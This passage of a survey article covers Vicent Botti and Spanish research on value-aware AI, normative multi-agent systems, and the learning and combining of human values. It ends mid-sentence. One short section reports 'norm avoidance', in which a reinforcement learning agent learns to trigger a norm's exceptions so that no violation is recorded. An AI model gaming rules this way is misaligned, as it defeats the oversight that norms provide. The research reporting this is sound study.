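# Vicent Botti on value-aware and ethical artificial intelligence in multi-agent systems

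## Botti, agent societies and the Spanish research on value-aware AI

Vicent Botti Navarro, who also publishes as Vicente Botti, is a computer scientist and full professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV). He works mainly on multi-agent systems, which are sets of agents that interact by cooperating, competing or negotiating. An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on its own to meet the goals its owner gives it. Since about 2021, several Spanish laboratories, including those of two of his long-standing collaborators, have tried to build agents that can represent human values and reason about them. This field is called value-awareness engineering. Botti led one of the field's government-funded projects, but much of the theory comes from colleagues in Barcelona and Madrid.

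Botti directs VRAIN, UPV's AI research institute, and is director general of ValgrAI, a Valencian graduate school and research network for AI. He still held both posts in December 2026, when VRAIN (2026) reported on his part in ValgrAI's prize ceremony. VRAIN took its present form in 2021, when two UPV research units merged, and had 119 members, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2024). Botti also founded UPV's Computer Technology and Artificial Intelligence group, headed its computer systems department and served as vice-rector for information technology. The Spanish AI association gave him its research award in 2005, its European counterpart made him a fellow in 2017, and he won Spain's national computer science prize in 2018.

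By May 2025, by the institute's own count, Botti had more than 450 international publications, had led 50 competitive projects and had supervised over 24 doctoral theses (VRAIN, 2025). The same source lists his main areas as intelligent manufacturing, multi-agent systems, real-time agents, agreement technologies and affective computing (programs that detect or simulate emotion). Ethics is not on the list, but it is part of a research line for which he is the scientific officer. According to VRAIN's *Intelligent agents / multi-agent systems, agreement technologies*, that line includes "ethical agents", programs that can represent principles and reason about them when a decision is complex. According to the annual report, the institute applies the theory of normative systems (societies of agents with rules) to put ethical values into AI. In January 2022, VRAIN posted a conversation about ethics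 and AI between Botti and the philosopher Adela Cortina (VRAIN, 2022).

### Agents, norms and values

A hypothetical car-sharing scheme shows how the terms relate. Forty households share ten electric cars, and each household has a software agent on a phone to book them. Different companies wrote the agents, and households can join or leave in any month. The scheme is therefore an open multi-agent system, whose operators cannot inspect or rewrite the agents that take part.

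Many agents in this tradition follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) describes it as a model in which propositions represent the state of the world, the goals and the available actions. One household's agent might hold the beliefs that car 3 has a 60% charge and that Marta starts work at nine, the desire to get her there on time, and the intention to book car 3 for 8:10. The agent stores these as explicit data that a developer can read and other code can check against a rule. A neural network that maps inputs straight to actions has no explicit list of beliefs, desires and intentions to inspect.

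The rules of the scheme are norms, which oblige, forbid or permit actions. An agent can break a norm and accept the penalty. Suppose drivers must bring a car back with at least 30% charge or pay €15. If Marta has to rush her father to hospital, her agent can work out that returning the car at 12% is worth the fine. Software that blocked the trip to prevent the violation would also prevent the hospital visit. Norms suit open systems because organisers can penalise violations even when they cannot control how agents decide. Natalia Criado's doctoral thesis, which Botti co-supervised, deals with agents that reason about norms in this way. VRAIN also studies conventions, which are norms that emerge from repeated interaction between agents without being imposed by an authority. In the car scheme, most agents might come to leave the car nearest the gate for a neighbour who walks with difficulty.

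A value is a more abstract standard, such as safety or fairness, by which people judge actions and outcomes. A value system is how a person or group interprets and weighs a set of values. Marta and her neighbour may both care about fairness and still disagree about the cars. Marta thinks every household should get the same number of rush-hour trips. Her neighbour, who has no bus stop, thinks the cars should go first to people with no other way to travel. Suppose a norm caps each household at four rush-hour trips a month, which narrows the gap between the heaviest and lightest users from nine trips to three. The norm agrees well with Marta's idea of fairness, but by her neighbour's it may make things less fair. Value alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour, or a norm's effect, agrees with given values, so it cannot be measured until someone decides whose value system applies.

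### Agreement technologies

Much of Botti's research on agents belongs to agreement technologies, a programme he developed with Carles Sierra of IIIA-CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council's AI institute near Barcelona, and Sascha Ossowski of the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid. VRAIN calls him a co-founder of the area. The area concerns large open systems in which agents, usually acting for people, negotiate agreements that every party accepts and that fit the norms in force. They can then ask one another for services under those agreements.

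In the car scheme, two agents want car 3 at 8:10. They can negotiate, and one might give up the morning in return for Saturday. One can argue its case by citing a medical appointment, and the other can challenge the argument. Norms limit the deals they can make, for example by banning the resale of slots. Each can check the other's reputation for keeping bargains. An organisation assigns roles, so that one agent schedules repairs and another collects fines.

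Mutual acceptance is a fairly weak test, however. Two agents can strike a deal that suits them both but leaves a third household without a car all week, and the negotiation may not account for this unfairness. Values were a natural next step, and both Sierra's and Ossowski's groups took it. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), including Sierra, objected that earlier work on machine ethics had attached values to actions or states as labels and left them out of the agent's reasoning. They added that it tended to ignore the norms of the agent's environment and the other agents in it, which have values of their own. These are objections one would expect from researchers who study agent societies. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, including Ossowski, tried to give the young field a common vocabulary in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*.

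VRAIN's research on agreement technologies also covers values. The annual report describes a design for privacy agents that advise children and adolescents about what they disclose on social networks. The agent considers the user's emotional state, preferences and values, along with social norms, before discussing safer options with them. Values are one of several inputs to this design, whereas they are the main object of study in the Barcelona research.

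### What value-aware AI is

Nardine Osman, a researcher at IIIA-CSIC, gave the field its clearest organising definition. Her *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (2025) defines a value-aware system as one that identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and can explain its own or others' behaviour in terms of those values. She derives a research roadmap from this definition, with three pillars: representing and learning values, aligning agents and societies with them, and using them to explain behaviour.

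Representation comes first because a program cannot compute a value such as "fairness" without a more precise definition. There is no one obvious formula; for income inequality alone, economists use the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Osman's group organises values in a taxonomy where abstract concepts branch into more concrete ones, down to properties that a program can check in a given state of the world. In the car scheme, "fairness" might branch down to "difference in rush-hour trips between households". *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), which Osman wrote with Mark d'Inverno, connects the model with research on values in social psychology.

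People often cannot state the formula they judge by, so a system may have to learn it. In a study with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, doctors look at patient cases and mark whether an action promotes, demotes or leaves unaffected each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit the doctors' answers by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. Learning a value system for a group is harder because its members differ. Osman suggests either aggregating the individual value systems into one or letting the members argue and negotiate until they agree on one, which applies agreement technologies to value systems themselves. Studies from 2026 take the learning of value systems further.

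Osman distinguishes aligning an individual agent, where researchers work on how it makes decisions, from aligning a society, where they work mostly on norms. Noriega and Plaza's *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values* describes how an engineer might do both. The stakeholders choose the values, and the designers then turn each value into something observable, pick the means to promote it, and measure the result. In their example, a city values sustainability, interprets it as a target for average water consumption per person, and pays households to install water-saving devices. The policy is simulated with one agent per household, and an agent need not care about sustainability itself. The simulation shows how far consumption falls, what the policy costs and whether each stakeholder would accept it.

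The procedure depends on Noriega and Plaza's explicit assumption that one can assess whether a value is satisfied by looking at the state of the world. Some of their colleagues would not accept this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a split between consequentialists, who judge a norm by the states it leads to, and those with a deontological view, for whom an action or norm has a moral meaning of its own. If the car scheme forbade agents to invent medical appointments, a consequentialist would judge the norm by who ended up with the cars, while on the deontological view it would support honesty whatever happened to the bookings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their ontology (a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them) by successfully encoding three earlier proposals in it, one from each camp and one that commits to neither. Rival theories can therefore share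 a vocabulary, which is useful, but they can still rank the same norms in opposite orders.

Explanation has progressed the least. Osman writes that research on it "remains underdeveloped" and plans to build it on her group's existing symbolic models of values. For now, the definition of value-aware AI describes a goal more than any existing system.

Osman presents value awareness as going beyond the value-alignment problem. She takes that problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and describes it as developing systems whose behaviour agrees with human values. In the car scheme, a booking platform that happens to spread rush-hour trips evenly is aligned with Marta's idea of fairness, even if no part of its code represents fairness. But it cannot detect that the neighbour understands fairness differently, or show Marta which value led to her losing a booking. A value-aware platform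 would have to do both. Osman also extends the idea to people. Her group is developing tools to help doctors and trainee firefighters see which values their possible actions promote.

How far this goes beyond alignment is debatable. "Abiding by" a value system is the same as alignment, and Russell also wants machines to learn what people care about. The clearest addition is the requirement to explain behaviour in terms of values, which is also the least-researched pillar.

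### VAE and VALAWAI

Two grants have paid for much of this research, and Botti's position in them differs sharply.

VAE (Value-Awareness Engineering) is a Spanish project (grant number TED2021-131295B) funded by Spain's science ministry with support from NextGenerationEU, the European Union's pandemic recovery programme. A suffix on the grant number identifies each subproject. IIIA-CSIC ran C31, on the foundations of value awareness, from 2022 to 2024 with Osman as principal investigator, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). UPV ran C32, with Botti as principal investigator. VRAIN lists C32 under a title that translates as "Value engineering in AI systems: tools for value-based decision-making", running from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2024. The numbering suggests a third subproject, plausibly held by Ossowski's group, but IIIA-CSIC and VRAIN each list only their own. Neither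 gives the amount of the grant.

Botti therefore had a leading part in VAE, as head of the Valencian subproject on decision tools, but this does not make him an author of the Barcelona theory. Osman's paper and Noriega and Plaza's both acknowledge C31, the subproject that Osman led.

VALAWAI, short for Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence, is a European project that Sierra leads and that runs from 2022 to 2026. Osman (2024) is one of its lead scientists. The European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, puts the EU's contribution at €3,926,432. VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements* name six partners:

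- CSIC, which coordinates the project and works on medical protocols and the software toolbox
- the Hospital del Mar research institute in Barcelona, for medical protocols and the study of moral cognition
- the Italian Institute of Technology and Ghent University, for social robots
- Sony Europe, for social media
- Studio Stelluti, for publicity and possible uses of the results

UPV is not among them, and no grant record or acknowledgement names Botti as a participant in the project. However, he and Sierra were both principal investigators, each for his own institute, in TAILOR, a European network on trustworthy AI that began in 2020.

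VALAWAI's aims are more ambitious than Osman's definition. *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, describes a component that performs "the same function as human moral consciousness". Its architecture is inspired by global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised regions at once. The practical product is a toolbox for developers, with trials in social media, social robots and medical decisions.

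Progress up to March 2025 was mostly preparatory. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the project's report for the preceding eighteen months, records a definition of the workspace model, a first software architecture and proposed measures of awareness. The partners had begun to collect data and hold focus groups in the three areas of application. In narrower findings, the moral values people express on social media helped to distinguish their views on immigration more finely, and a robot that combined a language model with live vision had completed six recorded interactions. None of this tests whether an artificial workspace improves a system's moral decisions. As the project neared its final phase, the European Innovation Council still listed validation in real-world settings as future work.

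Authorship of the main works, and Botti's relation to each, is as follows.

| Work | Authors | Botti's relation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral thesis on norms in multi-agent systems | Natalia Criado | Co-supervisor |
| Papers on "agentic AI" | Botti | Author |
| *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* | Montes and colleagues | Work of a collaborator's group (Sierra is a co-author) |
| *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* | Osman and d'Inverno | Colleagues' work |
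| *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* | Osman | Colleague's work; Osman led the Barcelona subproject of VAE |
| *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values* | Noriega and Plaza | Work from Sierra's institute |
| *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Work of a collaborator's group (Ossowski is a co-author) |

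## Norms in agent societies: designs and simulations

Early research on normative agents put the norms inside the agents' code. That works in a closed system whose agents share an objective and whose rules rarely change. In her doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco (2012) explained that it fails in an open system because circumstances change and make the programmed rules obsolete, and because agents meet others that follow different rules. An agent with hard-coded norms also obeys them blindly, so a badly designed norm can keep it from reaching its goal. The thesis proposes an agent that stores norms as data, apart from its beliefs and goals, and a platform that penalises agents for breaking them.

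Botti supervised the thesis with Estefanía Argente of UPV and Pablo Noriega. He led THOMAS, one of the three research projects behind it, and later co-wrote a journal article on the enforcement platform.

### How an agent reasons about a norm

Criado Pacheco's running example is a software assistant that plans car routes. It has to know that drivers must slow down in heavy rain, a norm that she writes as a list of seven parts:

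$$\langle \mathcal{O},\ \text{slow}(A),\ \text{carDriver},\ \text{heavyRain}(A),\ \neg\text{heavyRain}(A),\ \text{penalty},\ - \rangle$$

From left to right, the elements are the type of norm (an obligation), the action it concerns, the role it binds, the condition that activates it, the condition that ends it, the sanction and the reward. The dash means that drivers get no reward for complying. Because the norm is data, the assistant can pick it up while running, compare it with other norms or pass it to another agent.

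Her architecture, n-BDI, extends a version of the BDI model in which beliefs and desires come in degrees, so the assistant can be fairly sure that it is raining without being certain. In the first step, acquisition, the agent works out which norms are in force around it and whether to accept them, for instance because an authority issued them. It then checks which ones concern it. When heavy rain falls on area a1 and the user is a driver, the general norm produces an "instance", which binds this user to slow down there. An instance lasts until its expiry condition holds, even if whatever triggered it has passed. In the car-sharing scheme, for example, a duty to report damage might outlast the accident that created it.

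The agent then decides whether to obey the norm by estimating its willingness to comply from its interests, expectations and emotions. If it is willing, it internalises the norm, which may conflict with its existing desires. For example, slowing down in a1 could make the user late for work. To resolve such conflicts, the agent looks for the most coherent combination of beliefs, desires and norms, drops whatever does not fit, and uses the rest to guide its choice of action.

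An agent can therefore choose to violate an obligation. Criado Pacheco defends this by noting that people in all societies break rules deliberately. She also cites a claim by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi that no organisation has ever succeeded without systematic violations.

Some norms, called "constitutive" norms, define terms instead of giving orders. In one of her examples, exceeding 50 km/h in a Spanish town counts as a driving offence. Agents need these norms because they perceive speeds and places, while the rules refer to offences, and because the same act may count as something else in another institution.

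To test the whole architecture, Criado Pacheco modelled a burning building as a grid and sent in three kinds of fireman: one without norms, one simply constrained by norms, and one with the n-BDI architecture. She measured the percentages of victims and firemen who survived, along with overall success, and repeated the comparison at low, medium and high settings of two thresholds, one for risk and one for internalising norms. Survival is a sensible measure because counting obeyed norms would automatically favour blind obedience. In separate simulations, she randomly generated agents with 10, 50 or 100 goals and recorded how willing they were to comply. These experiments test the reasoning only in worlds that its designer built, so they cannot show that a human fire crew would reason in the same way.

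### Detecting and punishing violations

When agents can break norms, an open system needs a way to enforce them from outside the agents. Criado Pacheco's enforcement architecture, MaNEA, is part of Magentix2, a platform on which agents run and exchange messages. MaNEA divides the work between a norm manager and a norm enforcer. It tracks each norm from activation to expiry and observes what agents do in between. In the car scheme, the duty would begin when a driver takes a car and end when the car is returned. If the car's charge were below 30% on return, the €15 penalty would apply.

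She compared MaNEA with two rival architectures, first counting the messages that each needs to control a single norm and then increasing the number of agents, roles, norms and actions. This measures how much communication enforcement requires as a system grows, but not whether the sanctions deter anyone. Any monitor of this kind is also unable to verify some of what agents tell it. For example, it can record a car's charge, but it cannot tell whether the medical appointment that an agent mentions exists.

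### What emotions add

People also comply with norms out of shame or pride, even without a platform monitoring them. Botti and three co-authors address this in *Normative Emotional Agents* (Argente, Del Val and colleagues, 2022), using a taxi rank as their example. A driver who jumps the queue earns more that day, but the other drivers get angry and may shun him, and he may feel ashamed. If he cares mostly about his own income, he may feel satisfied instead.

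Argente and colleagues find four links between emotions and norms. Emotions influence an agent's decision to comply with a norm. Obeying or breaking the norm produces emotions in the agent and in those who see it. These emotions enforce unwritten norms that no authority polices, and with repetition they can turn a norm into a personal principle. None of the eight earlier designs they reviewed covers all four links.

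Their own proposed architecture attaches two extra items to each norm: the mood that complying with or violating it is expected to bring about in the agent or its society, and the emotion that doing so will trigger. When deciding whether to comply, the agent weighs the expected mood alongside the usual sanction and reward. After it acts, the triggered emotion updates its emotional state, which in turn updates its principles. A novice driver could learn the unwritten rule about queues by noticing how colleagues react.

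Argente and colleagues did not test this architecture but describe experiments by other groups. In one, agents competed for scarce food under a norm against attacking agents that were eating their own food. Agents with both norms and emotions ended up stronger and attacked less often than agents with norms alone. Another experiment simulated the evacuation of a Brazilian nightclub that caught fire, and its statistical results were close to those of the real event. The nightclub study is stronger evidence about people because its results can be compared with real behaviour, but similar totals do not show that the agents made decisions for the same reasons as the people did.

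Botti's colleagues at VRAIN have continued this research in papers he did not co-author. *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (Pérez, Argente and colleagues, 2022) concerns emotional agents written in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. *Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes* (Taverner, Cordova and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of pride and guilt in which the agent estimates in advance what it would feel.

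Emotions can, however, reinforce a bad norm as firmly as a good one. In the taxi example, a queue-jumper whose profits keep him happy may adopt the principle of always putting himself first. An agent that judges norms therefore needs a standard other than emotion.

### Judging norms by their outcomes

In the work of Montes and colleagues, agents judge norms by a set of values, which are treated as goals that depend on the context. For example, gender equality at work means equal recognition for equal work, in pay and promotion, while at home it means an even split of the chores. An agent can satisfy a goal to varying degrees, and each agent has a threshold at which it is content. If the goal is a low Gini index (which runs from 0, for perfect equality, to 1), an agent that cares deeply about equality will react to a modest gap in wealth, while another will tolerate a large one. To judge a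 norm, an agent works out or simulates the outcome that the norm encourages and checks it against its goals. Agents that disagree could then negotiate over which norms to adopt.

This was a proposal, with no implementation. A year earlier, two of its authors had already built the scoring part, with a human designer choosing the norms. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, define the alignment of a set of norms N with a value v as

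$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_v\left(\mathrm{out}(P_N)\right)\right]$$

Here P_N is a random course of events under the norms, and "out" gives its final state. The function f_v scores that state from −1, if it strongly opposes the value, to +1, if it strongly promotes it. E is the expected score, which they estimate by averaging over many simulated runs. The approach follows earlier formal work by Sierra and co-authors (2021), who also judged values by the outcomes of actions and saw norms as a way to promote desired behaviour.

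Montes and Sierra tested their method on an artificial society of 200 agents, including ten tax evaders. All agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100. At each step, they pay tax into a common fund at a rate that depends on which fifth of the wealth ranking they are in. The fund grows by 5% and is returned to the five groups in fixed shares. Evaders try to pay nothing, and those who get caught owe the tax plus a fine. The norms are the tax rates, the shares, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. An evolutionary search looked for the norms with the best alignment, scoring each candidate on 500 runs of ten steps.

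The designers had to define the values first. They defined equality as 1 minus twice the Gini index, and they counted fairness as high when the evaders end up in the poorest fifth.

| Norms | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Best for the two scores multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 |
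| Best for whichever score is lower | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that were best for equality almost eliminated inequality, with a Gini index of about 0.03, but left only 36% of evaders in the poorest group. In a sample run, most evaders became the richest members of society. The norms that were best for fairness put about 96% of evaders in the poorest group. They set a slightly lower fine than the equality norms, but taxed the two richest groups, where undetected evaders collect, at 66% and 72% and sent much of the money to the middle. Many law-abiding agents became poorer as a result. Few people would call that outcome fair, but the definition of fairness did not count these agents' losses.

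This simulation shows that the search can find high-scoring norms and that two values can conflict strongly. It shows very little about how norms change behaviour, because its agents make no decisions. Evaders always try to evade and everyone else always pays. A larger fine takes more money from evaders but never leads them to stop evading, and nobody works less or moves away when taxed at 72%. Montes and Sierra left out such reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents in a society make decisions. A simulation can show that a mechanism works under its assumptions, but other evidence is needed to tell whether real agents or people satisfy them.

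### Lawful agents and ethical agents

An agent can obey every rule and still act badly. Argente and colleagues quote Scottish regulations that provide a mild example at the taxi rank. A driver further back in the line must tell a customer that the first taxi has priority. The driver may then lawfully take the fare, but other drivers still frown on it.

Montes and colleagues reply most directly to this objection. They write that a norm is "not moral in itself" and is moral only as far as its effects agree with the values of the society's members. An agent that understands those effects could help replace a bad norm or decide to break it. Criado Pacheco's agent can also break norms, but it does so because of its interests, expectations and emotions, which may have nothing to do with ethics.

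The reply is good as far as it goes, but it moves the difficulty from the norms to the values. A human designer decides what each value means, and the tax simulation shows how a doubtful policy can score well under a plausible definition of fairness. An agent with badly chosen values would break good norms, which is a reason to keep the sanctions. The reply also holds only if outcomes are all that matter. Montes and Sierra contrast their method with one by Serramià and colleagues, in which the designer states directly which values each norm supports. They criticise that method for giving no further justification, but their own scoring functions also rest on a designer's judgement. The advantage of their method is that others can inspect the simulated outcome and object to it, as with the impoverished taxpayers.

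### Norm-aware agents in 2026

Fourteen years after Criado Pacheco's thesis, researchers are still trying to make norm-aware agents practical to build. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues want an agent that can add steps to its plan to comply with a norm, break a norm knowingly, or switch to another plan when a norm would make the first less worthwhile. They reviewed seven earlier approaches and found that none did all of this on an unmodified BDI platform.

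Their method turns each norm into a goal with three possible plans: violate it, comply with it, or do nothing because it does not apply. The developer labels each plan with its consequences, such as cost, speed or loss of reputation, and the agent picks the plan whose consequences it prefers. For example, a commuter needs a train ticket that costs 1 unit, and the anticipated fine for travelling without one is 1.5. A commuter who values spending on the public good counts the ticket at half its price and buys it, while one who resents such spending counts it at double and rides without paying. If driving becomes cheap enough, the agent takes the car.

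The agent chose as intended in all six situations that Winikoff and colleagues describe. They demonstrate this on only one small example, and leave building a larger system and measuring how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down to future work. The example also supports the objection about lawfulness, because a norm-aware agent can take a rule into account but still acts on its preferences, and here the agent knowingly dodges the fare.

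Agents that learn by trial and error can also learn to game norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, pairs such an agent with advisors that argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation. He identified this problem, "norm avoidance", while developing the system. If the car scheme waived the 30% rule in emergencies, for example, an agent might learn to bring about whatever counts as an emergency, and the platform would record no violation. Alcaraz formally defines the problem and proposes a way to reduce it. The problem matters well beyond his system because explicit exceptions are one of the main attractions of norms that agents can reason about.

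Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, define equilibrium for a whole society as alignment between its norms and its members' values. The equilibrium does not last, because members come and go and both norms and values change. They set out the challenges of detecting and correcting misalignment, but so far this is a research agenda and not a tested method. They propose correcting misalignment either by refining the norms, much as Montes and Sierra do, or by influencing the members' values, which is far more contentious when the members are people.

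## Representing, learning and combining values: models and experiments

To judge a norm or a booking by people's values, a program needs a checkable definition of each value, an estimate of how much weight each person gives it, and a way to proceed when people disagree. The research on these problems comes from Botti's institute and from the groups of his long-standing collaborators. Two papers contain the main experiments, and Botti is not an author of either. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), who belong to Ossowski's group in Madrid, study how a program can learn values. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), all but one of whom work at VRAIN, study how to combine the values of many people. Botti's VAE subproject, C32,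 helped fund their research, while the Madrid group acknowledges the third subproject, C33.

### From a word to a property

Osman and d'Inverno (2024) formalize the value taxonomy in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*. Abstract concepts branch down to properties that a program can check, and each concept or property can have an importance, which in their example ranges from −1 (opposed) to 1 (fully supported).

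uHelp, a phone app through which people find help with everyday tasks, illustrates the model. A community of single mothers defined fairness as a balance between giving and receiving help, because they wanted to avoid members who only asked for help. Volunteers who supported older people rejected that definition, since older people often need help and can't give any in return. The volunteers defined fairness as sharing the work evenly among themselves. A program can check this by measuring how far the distribution of tasks is from an equal one.

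Even "balanced give and take" can be defined by several different properties. If the app compares a member's requests with the number of times others chose that member to help, someone who often volunteers but is never chosen loses the right to ask. Counting the member's offers to help instead avoids this. A property can also describe an action itself, such as never lying, so users of the model need not judge by outcomes alone.

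To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, and take the average:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} I(p)\, s(p)$$

Suppose proportionate requests have importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, while an even workload has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The alignment is then (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. The formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, so a community that satisfied both perfectly would score only 0.75. A score is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same taxonomy.

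Engineers have to write these properties and may have to rewrite them for each new group. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* mentions that firefighters in Costa Rica hold very different values from firefighters in Catalonia. The work of writing the properties is one reason to have programs learn values instead.

### Learning from comparisons and behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide learning into two steps. The program first learns what each value means in a given setting, then how much weight each agent gives it. In their running example, a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower motorway. Scores closer to zero are better.

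| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver, who values efficiency over sustainability, takes the motorway even though the city route is more efficient. Someone who saw only this choice might conclude that the driver values sustainability more.

To learn what a value means, the program uses experts' comparisons of whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as a complete route. Watching someone choose the best option is not enough, because a person who always picks *a* over *b* and *c* reveals nothing about how *b* compares with *c*. The experts also have to say how much better one trajectory is, since the size of the difference matters once values compete. They give this as a number between 0 and 1:

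$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}$$

Here A(τ) measures how well trajectory τ agrees with the value, and a y of 0.5 is a tie. Comparing the city route with the motorway gives a y of about 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network scores each step of a trajectory and adds up the scores, and training adjusts the network until its y values match the experts'. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if training fully succeeds and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

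The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. The program starts with a guess at the weights and works out how an agent with those weights would act. It then compares how often this agent and the real one take each action in each state, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

Both tests used simulated agents. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building, guided by professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at high risk). Evacuating people from an intense fire scores well on proximity but can score badly on professionalism. In Roadworld, drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency as they cross a network of 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. After training, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories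 and checked whether the learned model ranked the two trajectories in each pair the same way as the true model. They repeated every experiment ten times.

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used in training | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Different sets of weights tested | 6 | 10 |
| Correct rankings with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Correct rankings with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

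In Firefighters, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. In Roadworld, some were much less accurate. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, and still chose the same routes. On this map, driving on faster roads also tends to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel.

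This error hardly matters for predicting routes, but it matters for explaining them, which Osman's definition of value-aware AI requires. A system with these weights would tell a driver who does not care about fuel use that sustainability had influenced the choice of route. Data from more trips on the same map would not fix the error, because both sets of weights already account for every trip.

The high accuracies are also partly due to favourable conditions. The training comparisons came directly from the true scores, without human inconsistency. In Roadworld, each value is one of the three quantities that the network receives as input (fuel, comfort cost and time), so the perfect score there is not much of an achievement. For the weights, the program had access to each agent's complete decision policy, whereas an observer of a real driver would see only a limited number of trips. The simulated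 agents also act on their values and use other considerations only to break ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results carry over to real data. They have tried a similar framework on real data for one-off choices, but not for sequences of decisions.

Their method also assumes that everyone understands each value the same way and differs only in the weights they give it. That may be reasonable in medicine, where the profession has largely settled what "autonomy" or "beneficence" means. The method would fail for Marta and her neighbour in the car-sharing scheme, because they disagree about what fairness is, and no choice of weights can express that disagreement.

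### A single consensus

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, treat the combining of value systems as the last of three tasks, after identifying the relevant values and estimating each person's value system. A team mostly from IIIA-CSIC had proposed a method for it a year earlier. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the one set of numbers T that is closest to everybody's own, where "closest" depends on a parameter p:

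$$U_p = \left[\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i\,\bigl|T_i[j] - T[j]\bigr|^{p}\right]^{1/p}$$

T_i[j] is person i's judgement on item j, and w_i is that person's influence. With p = 1, the method minimises total disagreement and gives what its designers call the utilitarian solution. As p increases, large disagreements count for more. At p = ∞, only the largest disagreement matters, which gives the egalitarian solution. If four people rate the safety of a car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, the utilitarian consensus is 3, the average (p = 2) is 3.5 and the egalitarian consensus is 4, halfway between the extremes.

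The choice of p can reverse the result. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) uses the European Values Study, a large survey, to estimate how 34 countries weigh religiosity against permissiveness. When countries were weighted by population, the utilitarian consensus gave more weight to permissiveness, by 0.556 to 0.444. The egalitarian consensus gave more weight to religiosity, by 0.58 to 0.42. That 0.58 is the midpoint between the two most extreme countries, Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), so the other 32 have no effect. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change an egalitarian consensus.

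The method worked less well on a second dataset, where its results would not help a council choose a policy. In 2020, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân took part in a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online consultation on energy policy. They divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices in writing. Researchers then estimated which of five values each person considered relevant to each policy, marking a 1 for relevant and a 0 otherwise. For 795 participants, the utilitarian consensus was 0 for every combination of value and policy, because no combination had a majority. The highest share was 45.2%, for leadership as a reason for the municipality to take charge. The egalitarian consensus was 0.5 throughout, because every combination had at least one 1 and one 0.

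### Several agreements at once

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues respond by letting a population settle on several agreements. They define a value system as a set of values, a set of alternatives, a decision matrix that rates each alternative under each value, and a list of weights that add up to 1. The matrix records what a person takes each value to mean in practice, and the weights record how much each value matters to them, so the definition can represent the dispute between Marta and her neighbour.

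In their example, four friends decide whether to travel by private car or by car sharing. They rate each option from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety. Friend 2 thinks he drives badly, so he gives the private car 3 for safety and car sharing 5. He also cares about safety more than the others do, giving it a weight of 0.6. Friend 3 also gives the private car 3 for safety, but gives safety a weight of only 0.3.

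A utility function measures how much a person loses when the group's matrix X differs from their own:

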